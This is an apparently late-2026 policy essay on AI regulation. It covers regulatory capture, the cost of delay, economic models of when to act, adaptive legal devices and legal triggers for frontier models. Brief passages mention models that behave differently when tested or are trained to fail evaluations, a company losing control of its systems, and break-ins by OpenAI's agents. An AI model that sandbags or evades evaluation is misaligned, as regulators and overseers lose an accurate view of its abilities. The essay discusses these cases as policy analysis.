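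A transition-specific law has the first feature almost by definition, but it need not have the others. If Congress limited how far a company may let its models run their own research, the burden would fall on the company creating the risk, and the limit would come from the normal legislative process. The Fable 5 order does worse on Kapoor and Narayanan's test than such a statute would. Their objections and those of other critics each apply to different laws, so they should be considered separately.

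**Regulatory capture** occurs when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* draws an analogy with makers of new drugs, who could design an approval process for generics that is so costly that none reach the market. In AI, the equivalent would be safety tests that only the largest companies can afford. Developers who give their models away would find it especially hard to pay for these tests, since they may earn nothing from the models.

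Karpf argues, more specifically, that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to demand of its rivals. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator who does the same work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the government's authority behind them.

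Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, so his plan isn't purely voluntary, but such a requirement doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. Bullock sees the same danger in an Illinois law under which AI companies pay their own auditors, because auditors would compete to cause them the least trouble. He proposes a federal agency that licenses auditors and sets rules on conflicts of interest. This would help only if the agency stayed independent, and Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, doubts that it could. He says technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

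Public opinion could work against the companies' influence. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek does not give the sample size or the full wording of the questions. The wording matters a great deal because "guardrails" could mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban on superintelligence. More than half of respondents also expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which suggests that many had present-day harms in mind. The poll is good evidence that people want some AI law and do not want companies to write it, but it is little evidence of whether they support laws aimed at the transition.

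One objection to special laws is that they could delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has personal reasons to take the harm from delay seriously.

About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of everyone alive. So even if general AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, fewer than one person in a hundred would die because of a year's delay. If the delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. On Christiano's estimates, a well-used year could plausibly reduce the risk by that much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the delay might barely reduce the risk, and people would have died for almost no benefit.

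The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as higher incomes, and future generations, who would lose far more from a catastrophe than from a delay. It applies only to laws that delay useful AI, and a duty to report near misses, for example, would hardly delay new cures.

One objection to special laws is that the government lacks the expertise to apply them well. Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of added procedure and veto points have made the US government bad at ordinary policymaking. An agency that struggles to hire engineers could easily approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

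Their own alternative, however, would require even more from government. They want it to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding and fixing security flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen their orders better. As the two admit, this requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the federal government is not known for doing any of these well. Bullock draws the opposite conclusion from this weakness and wants Congress to start building expertise now, because an agency cannot acquire it in days or even months.

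Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to "nonproliferation", which means restricting access to models to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent that it does, because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Restricting a model's release might therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few months but leave hospitals as vulnerable as before. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that blocking the spread of AI will fail, but treats the delay before a capability spreads as time to build defences.

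Past controls on software lend some support to this objection. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the controls had lasted, they would have weakened the security they were meant to protect.

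But encryption and nonproliferation are both about misuse by outsiders. Christiano fears that a company will lose control of its own systems, possibly before it sells them to anyone. Resilience would help in that case too, since a well-defended hospital is harder for either a criminal or a runaway agent to attack, but it would not stop a company from building systems it cannot control.

Another objection is that special laws can concentrate power in the state. A government that decides which models a company may release can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Kapoor and Narayanan already see worrying examples, including the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ask advocates of strong intervention whether they would go as far as banning downloadable models, requiring approval for every release, or restricting where AI researchers may travel. Unless advocates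 set limits in advance, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands for intervention to grow with each new capability.

That is a reasonable demand of any bill. Yet the Fable 5 order shows that a president can already do a great deal without a special law. A statute could narrow that power by naming the grounds for blocking a model, setting deadlines and allowing an appeal to the courts. It would do so only if it replaced the improvised powers, because a president who kept both could choose whichever was more convenient.

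### Which premises carry the most weight

The most important claim about the danger is that some harm would be severe and hard to reverse. If that is true, even a fairly small chance of a fast transition justifies planning, and damages awarded afterwards cannot undo the harm. Otherwise, legislators could wait for harm to appear and then amend general law, even if the transition came quickly. For the law, whether people could recover from a serious failure of control matters more than the dates that Christiano and his critics dispute.

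The claim that a law would do more good than harm is just as important, but nobody can judge it for special laws in general, because the objections apply to different kinds of law. Regulatory capture is the main danger where companies help write technical standards or pay their own auditors. It is much less of a danger with liability rules, which large companies have little reason to want. Lost benefits count against broad delays and restrictions on release, while officials' limited expertise counts most against laws that require them to judge each model. The fear of state power applies mainly to licensing that gives officials wide discretion, and the objection to nonproliferation does not apply to laws about what happens inside a company.

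A narrow limit on recursive self-improvement without human involvement avoids more of these objections than most proposals do, because it leaves existing products alone and applies to the few companies able to attempt such self-improvement. Narayanan himself calls this closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than the amount of computing power behind a model. He doubts that it would lead to superintelligence but thinks it could destroy the balance that keeps people in control. Officials would still need enough expertise and access to tell whether the people involved were really overseeing the research.

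## Acting early or waiting for evidence

Even a law that would do more good than harm can come too early or too late. If Congress limits self-improving AI before anyone understands how it would work, the law may forbid harmless research and miss the dangerous kind. But a company may already have built the kind of system the law should have prevented if Congress waits for that understanding.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

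The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. Once they can see the harms, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about smog, cities had grown up around the car. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply later, and to keep looking for mistakes after they had decided, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

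The International AI Safety Reports, which a large group of experts writes for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describe a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. Governments that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent harm. Collingridge had in mind a technology that becomes hard to change over decades as people come to rely on it. Bengio and his colleagues worry more about speed, because AI capabilities can jump from one model to the next. A company could also lose control of a model that it uses only internally, before the public depends on it.

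Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". A government cannot restore a valley it has flooded for a dam, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the dam looks slightly better than the valley today. Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, because building a dangerous system may close off choices for good, and so may a law that ends a promising line of research. The law is somewhat easier to undo, since a legislature can repeal it, while nobody can erase the world's knowledge of an algorithm. Repeal is still difficult, because the companies and officials that benefit from a law will defend it.

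### A worked example

Suppose a harm is real with probability *p*, and would cost society *L* if nobody prevented it. Acting against it costs *C*. A government that acts now pays *C* in any case and prevents the whole loss if the harm is real, so acting now is worth *pL* − *C* compared with doing nothing. A government that waits learns the truth first. If the harm is real, it then pays *C* but can prevent only a fraction *r* of the loss. If the harm is not real, it pays nothing. Waiting is worth *p*(*rL* − *C*), as long as late action still prevents more than it costs. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting now is better when

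*pL*(1 − *r*) > *C*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the average loss that becomes impossible to prevent during the wait. The right side is the average saving from not acting against a harm that turns out not to exist.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 100, acting to prevent it costs 5, and 40% of the loss can still be prevented if the government waits to learn whether the danger is real. Acting now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, and waiting is worth 0.1 × (40 − 5) = 3.5. The government can also spend 1 on preparing while it waits, by hiring experts, securing access to the companies and drafting the rules, so that 90% of the loss can still be prevented. Preparing is worth 0.1 × (90 − 5) − 1 = 7.5, more than either alternative.

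These numbers are only illustrative, and other values reverse the order:

| Chance that the harm is real | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 5% | 0 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 25 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

With these costs, waiting is best if the chance of harm is below 2%, preparing is best from there to about 27%, and acting at once is best above that. Preparing is best over a wide range, so people who disagree a lot about the danger could still agree to prepare. When preparation is impossible and the chance of harm is 10%, waiting is better than acting at once if more than 55% of the loss would still be preventable, or if acting costs more than about 6.7.

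The example favours preparation in one respect, because it assumes that the truth always comes out in time. If the warning came only half the time, preparing would be worth 3.25 and acting now would be worth 5. Preparing is the better choice only if the warning comes in at least seven cases out of ten. A regulator that could respond quickly therefore gains little from its speed if it cannot see inside the companies.

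Waiting for evidence also requires someone to act on it when it arrives. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the White House then briefly considered making companies submit such models for government review before release. But the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary programme.

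### Economic models of when to act

The worked example leaves out how people learn about a harm and what they give up by waiting. Economists have modelled both and reach different answers, mainly because they start from different assumptions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, but some sectors that switch cannot switch back if the disaster comes. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come. In their numerical example, this chance starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. In the same example, half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back after a disaster, and the damages would be one to five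 times what those sectors produce.

On these assumptions, the economy should adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay now makes little difference. But if the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

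In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The model is less informative about a very fast transition. It requires the new technology to improve at a slower rate than people discount the future, 4% a year in the example, so it cannot represent a century of progress in a few years. It also assumes that learning comes with time, however little anyone uses the technology.

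Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges that last assumption. In his model, regulators learn about harms only when people use the technology, and wider use makes the harms easier to spot. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 3, and a gain in the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as a gain in the first. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But full use also reveals whether it is harmful, so society can keep it if it is safe and drop it if not, which makes the second period worth 0.54 on average. The expected gain over both periods is therefore 0.34, even though a regulator who could learn nothing from use would have refused the technology.

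If society cannot drop the technology, the same trial loses 0.38. Gans finds that in this case a regulator who starts out optimistic should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a small trial to learn from it. He contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without anyone adopting the technology. Lab learning is no reason to hurry, and it can be a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible.

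AI involves both kinds of learning. A laboratory test can show whether a model knows how to attack a power grid, but it can hardly show whether chatbots make students lazy. Testing can also cause harm, as the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed. And a company may find out whether its models can safely run their own research only by letting them try. The assumptions in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) are closer to that last case. People learn as they develop a technology, but they cannot undo the research. Under these conditions, it makes more sense to take small steps and pause to look at the results than to stop for a long time or rush ahead.

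In a separate model, Gans finds that after-the-fact tools, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This supports waiting where the company could pay for the harm.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States today at six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should use AI. As people grow richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

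How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. Society should then stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% of a year's consumption from the start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

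His second model has a single gamble at the start, and asks for the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and lifespans doubled | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify far more, because the years gained offset the years that might be lost. Much of the argument over whether to hurry is therefore about how far AI-driven medicine could extend lives. Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people live longer. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that giving it much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%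 if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if they double.

The 91% figure is hard to accept, and it comes partly from an assumption that Jones questions. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

Jones also compares using AI with never using it, rather than with using it later, though he notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the risk. If the risk of extinction is 10% today and two years of work would cut it to 3%, someone whose limit is 4.9% should refuse now and accept in two years. Someone whose limit is 29% could accept today but would still do better to wait, because seven percentage points of extinction risk matter much more than two years of benefits. A high tolerance for risk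 is therefore a reason to hurry only if waiting would achieve nothing, which depends largely on how much safety research can reduce the risk in that time.

### Laws built for uncertainty

Legislators can write a law that changes as the evidence does, so they do not have to choose between a full set of restrictions now and none until later. Four ways of doing this are common.

**If-then commitments** settle in advance what developers must do if a particular warning sign appears. For example, if a model can do most of a company's AI research without help, a law might require the company to get outside approval before using it that way. People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule, because those who expect no runaway self-improvement give up little by accepting limits that apply only if it begins.

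The main weakness of an if-then commitment is that developers may not detect the condition that triggers it. They may test too seldom, or choose a test that the dangerous model passes. They may also watch for the wrong warning sign if the danger arises in a way nobody anticipated. And where the commitment is only a company's own promise, the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes expensive.

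**Sunset clauses** make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They reduce the loss from acting too early. Suppose that in the worked example Congress could drop its law once the harm turned out not to be real, and that this reduced the loss from the mistake from 5 to 2. Acting now would then be worth 7.7, slightly more than preparing.

Legislatures often renew expiring laws out of habit. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 made fourteen of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse by accident. A law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired in October 2025, during a deadlock over the federal budget, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

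Choosing an expiry date also means guessing how fast the technology will move. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. That is twice the time OpenAI has given itself to get from an automated research intern to an automated researcher. The override would also have stopped a useful form of learning by doing. CSIS calls the states laboratories because they have tried different AI bills and shown which ones can pass.

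**Standby emergency powers** take effect only when an official declares that a serious danger is close. California's legislature passed an early version in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept the idea. Days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins, two members of Congress revived it by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would also require developers to maintain the means to slow or stop their models, so that they could carry out a shutdown order.

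The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced the same day, shows how legislators can limit such a power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This partly answers the fear that a president would use a new power alongside the improvised ones, though an official could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control.

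Officials can use such a power well only if they have good information. Under the July version, a licensed outside auditor who found an imminent risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would need to have an auditor. The word "imminent" is another problem, because a company that hands over its research to AI gradually may never reach a point where catastrophe looks imminent, even if the steps together are dangerous. Officials may also hesitate to use a drastic power for the first time.

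**Delegated rule-making** leaves the details to an agency, which can revise them without a new vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. An agency can respond faster than a legislature, but it can also miss its deadlines or come to depend on the companies it regulates. Vague delegations have been riskier in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

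A law can also let an agency adjust its rules in only one direction. The July version would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the agency might have to ask Congress for a new law.

### The cost of legislative delay

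All four devices help only once the law is in force. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. In December the Act was still a bill, and its sponsor had revised it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft broader than the FRONTIER Act, would start only 18 months after it passed. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, promised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would be "built to adapt as the technology changes". But even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would not have started until June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an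 automated AI researcher.

In the TasteVal study, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled about every three months. If that trend holds, efficiency will grow about 64-fold in 18 months. The quality of their best results has grown more slowly, and at that rate would grow only about 2.4-fold over the same period. Neither figure measures danger, but they show that legislators who write an 18-month delay into a law cannot know whether the law will take effect in a world much like the present one or in a very different one.

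Delay also reduces the value of preparing. In the worked example, preparation was worth 7.5 because 90% of the loss was still preventable when the warning came. If the law took so long to start that only 60% of the loss was still preventable, preparation would be worth 4.5, and acting at once would be better.

The SAFE AI draft reduces this problem by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But if the measures needed to identify which model to halt start 18 months later, the power may go unused when it is needed. Some of the wait is unavoidable, because an agency has to hire people and write standards that do not exist yet. Reporting duties could start much sooner. The largest developers already send California reports on safety incidents and on the risks of their internal models, and they could send the same reports to the federal government within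 weeks.

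## How a law can define what it covers

A duty to report incidents could start within weeks, but only if the law makes clear who has to report. Lawmakers usually do this with a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a developer or a model under the law. No legislature or court has settled how to test for "general AI", which would be the obvious condition for laws about the transition.

### Why general AI has no legal test

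People can discuss AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people without agreeing on the details, but a judge would need to know which tasks count and how skilled the people are. The judge would also need to know whether the system may fail one time in ten, or use a million dollars of computing on one answer. A model that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but cannot run a six-month project passes or fails depending on who writes the list of tasks. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), but nobody had the authority to confirm or reject that.

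Parts of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so, but they left open what the panel should look for. Two companies can accept that uncertainty, but if people can go to prison for breaking a law, it has to be clear beforehand what the law forbids.

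Legislators therefore look for measurable substitutes. The main candidates are training compute, measured capability, the developer's size or spending, the share of its AI research that AI does, and how fast its models improve.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is the only one of the five measures that a regulator can apply to a particular model before it exists, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The estimate is roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. An auditor can check the figure against the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice,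 the chips perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. In the US, the threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the federal draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

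Any fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer among the best. Under the federal draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would recommend each year whether to update key definitions, starting no later than 2028. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about two-thirds between recommendations.

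Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, and a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems. A developer can deliberately stay under the threshold, most simply by ending training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get much of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating that training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Enforcing such a rule depends on proving where the training data came from, and the best evidence may be in the logs of the company whose model the developer copied.

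### Measured capability

A capability trigger comes closer to what lawmakers worry about. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a company network, and the law would apply if the model succeeded in, say, half of its attempts. The developer, CAISI or a licensed private auditor could run the test.

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the same model may succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. A developer that wants to avoid the law has little reason to look for those improvements, and could even train the model to fail. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A model can also score above its real ability if it was trained on similar questions. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, but makes it harder for companies to know in advance whether the law will cover their models.

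Even when everybody is honest, a test score can be too imprecise to decide whether a law applies. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's TasteVal score, for example, ran from 1.15 to 4.37. If a law applied from a score of 2, neither the company nor the regulator could show in court whether the model's true score reached that threshold. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many tasks, each with human experts for comparison.

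### Size and spending

Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since accountants already audit it. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a company counts as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state laws set no minimum revenue for ordinary frontier developers. The draft places heavier duties on large frontier developers. The sponsors' summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), defines these as frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 uses the same figure for its large developers.

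Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory funded by investors can train an enormous model before it has sold anything. Research spending tracks model development more closely. SB 27, a bill introduced in California's legislature on December 7, 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Computing and staff pay both count towards the $1 billion.

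A company close to that threshold could relabel research as product engineering, or get computing from a partner at far below the market price. It could also move some of the work into a subsidiary, although this would not reduce its counted spending if the law adds up the spending of all companies under common control.

### Automated research and the rate of progress

A limit on automated AI research would ideally apply when AI does more than some share of the work, but there are several ways to calculate that share. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month. Agents now do 80 of those tasks and also run 700 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with. The agents do 80% of the old work and 97.5% of all the work. If the 20 tasks left to people include every decision about what to study next, both percentages understate people's role. Only the company has the records, so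 a regulator would have to rely on its reports or send in auditors. A company could also keep the official AI share low by having an engineer click "approve" on each step.

Some proposals avoid the percentage. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a legal waiting period before a new model may help to improve the next one, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, puts the proposed length at 60 to 90 days. SB 27 contains a similar delay, which runs from the last change to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters). A company can log that date, but it is still open to argument whether an agent that repairs the company's software is doing AI research. SB 27 would also cap the percentage of computing that goes to frontier research. Auditors could measure this more easily, but it doesn't show how much of the research is automated, since a company whose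 researchers ran every experiment by hand could exceed the cap.

An evaluator would measure the rate of capability growth by testing a company's best model on the same scale at two dates. Over a short interval, small measurement errors greatly affect the estimated rate. If a model's true score rises 20% in three months and each measurement has a standard error of 5%, the measured rise will usually fall between 4% and 38%, which compounds to anything from 19% to about 260% a year. Measuring over a full year narrows the range to between 80% and 138%, but the result comes only after the year of fast growth has ended. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also varied so much with the method of analysis that the analyst's choices could decide whether a legal limit of 1.5 times the historical rate applied.

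A growth trigger also tends to single out the wrong companies. A company that starts far behind and catches up grows very fast, while a leader with a dangerous model may be growing slowly. A company could also make its growth look slower by searching harder for its model's best performance at the first test than at the second. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that SB 27 could lead to absolute limits on capability as well as speed limits. An absolute limit would cover the slow-growing leader, but setting one requires a good enough capability test.

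### Three invented developers

If three developers sell equally capable models in both Europe and the United States, a law aimed at dangerous models should cover all of those models or none.

- A large company trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has $30 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion a year on frontier research. Agents do 60% of that research, and its models became 1.8 times as capable over the past year.
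- A follower matches that model with 6 × 10^25 operations by learning from its outputs. It has $200 million in revenue and spends $300 million. Agents do 20% of its research, and its models became four times as capable.
- A laboratory uses 3 × 10^26 operations. It has $10 million in revenue and spends $2 billion of its investors' money. Agents do 80% of its research, and its models became 2.5 times as capable.

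| Trigger | Large company | Follower | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| State laws: over 10^26 operations | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Federal draft: over 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| SB 53 and federal draft, large developers: over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed |
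| SB 27: over 10^25 operations and $1 billion research spending | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Invented capability test set just below the three models' level | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented limit: agents do over 50% of research | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Invented limit: capability more than doubles in a year | Missed | Covered | Covered |

The follower falls outside every American text in the table. Lowering the revenue thresholds would not change this, because the follower would still not meet the compute condition. This gap matters more if the law is meant to stop criminals from misusing models, because the follower's product is as dangerous as the original and may have weaker safeguards. It matters less if the law is meant to control the first development of a new capability, because the follower needs somebody else's stronger model to learn from.

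One problem with the federal draft is that it would leave the laboratory, which is training the largest model of the three, with fewer duties than it has now. The state laws give the laboratory the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. The draft would override those laws and give it none of a frontier developer's duties.

The EU rule does best here, but its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations also covers many models that are no longer close to the frontier. The Commission therefore has to spend time on developers who argue, perhaps rightly, that their models are harmless.

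### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover the large companies developing the most capable AI, rather than particular models or uses. They doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to capability, because developers now improve their models so much by other methods. They also think many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it guards its algorithms and what it does with models it has not released.

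The July 2026 break-ins support that second argument because it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covered OpenAI's internal model. A duty that applied to OpenAI as a company would have avoided the question. Banking law works similarly, in that supervisors examine the whole bank instead of licensing each loan. A high spending threshold also spares universities and small firms from working out whether the law covers each new model.

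The main objection to a spending trigger is that it misses companies that match a large company's model at far lower development cost. It will miss more of them as methods improve. It can also cover too much, since a bank or a carmaker might spend a billion dollars on AI without building anything near the frontier. SB 27 deals with this second problem by adding its compute condition, which combines the two approaches. Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because a regulator in Washington can test a Chinese model that anyone can download but cannot audit the payroll of the company that made it.

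Limits on automated AI research seem better applied to companies than to individual models, because the research runs across many models and only a few rich companies can automate most of it. Rules about releasing dangerous models need to cover small developers too, so a capability test fits better, even though it is imprecise.

### Whether "superintelligence" can carry legal duties

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to put a definition of superintelligence into law. Their outline of September 3, 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. AI that matches people across a broad range is closer to general AI than to superintelligence. If Brockman was right about Astra, which OpenAI released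 the same day, the definition might have covered it.

The bill that followed on September 23 is narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A court would still have to decide whose performance counts. If the standard is an average person, a strong current model might already qualify on tasks that need only a computer. If it is the best specialist in each domain, current models are much further from qualifying. The number of domains is just as unclear, since someone could list "mathematics" as one domain or as fifty.

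These gaps matter more than usual because violators could face up to 20 years in prison. US courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A judge asked whether an AI system could disempower humanity would also be guessing, because nobody can run that test. But the Court saw no general problem with applying a risk standard to what somebody actually did, so prosecutors might succeed if they had a real system and strong test results.

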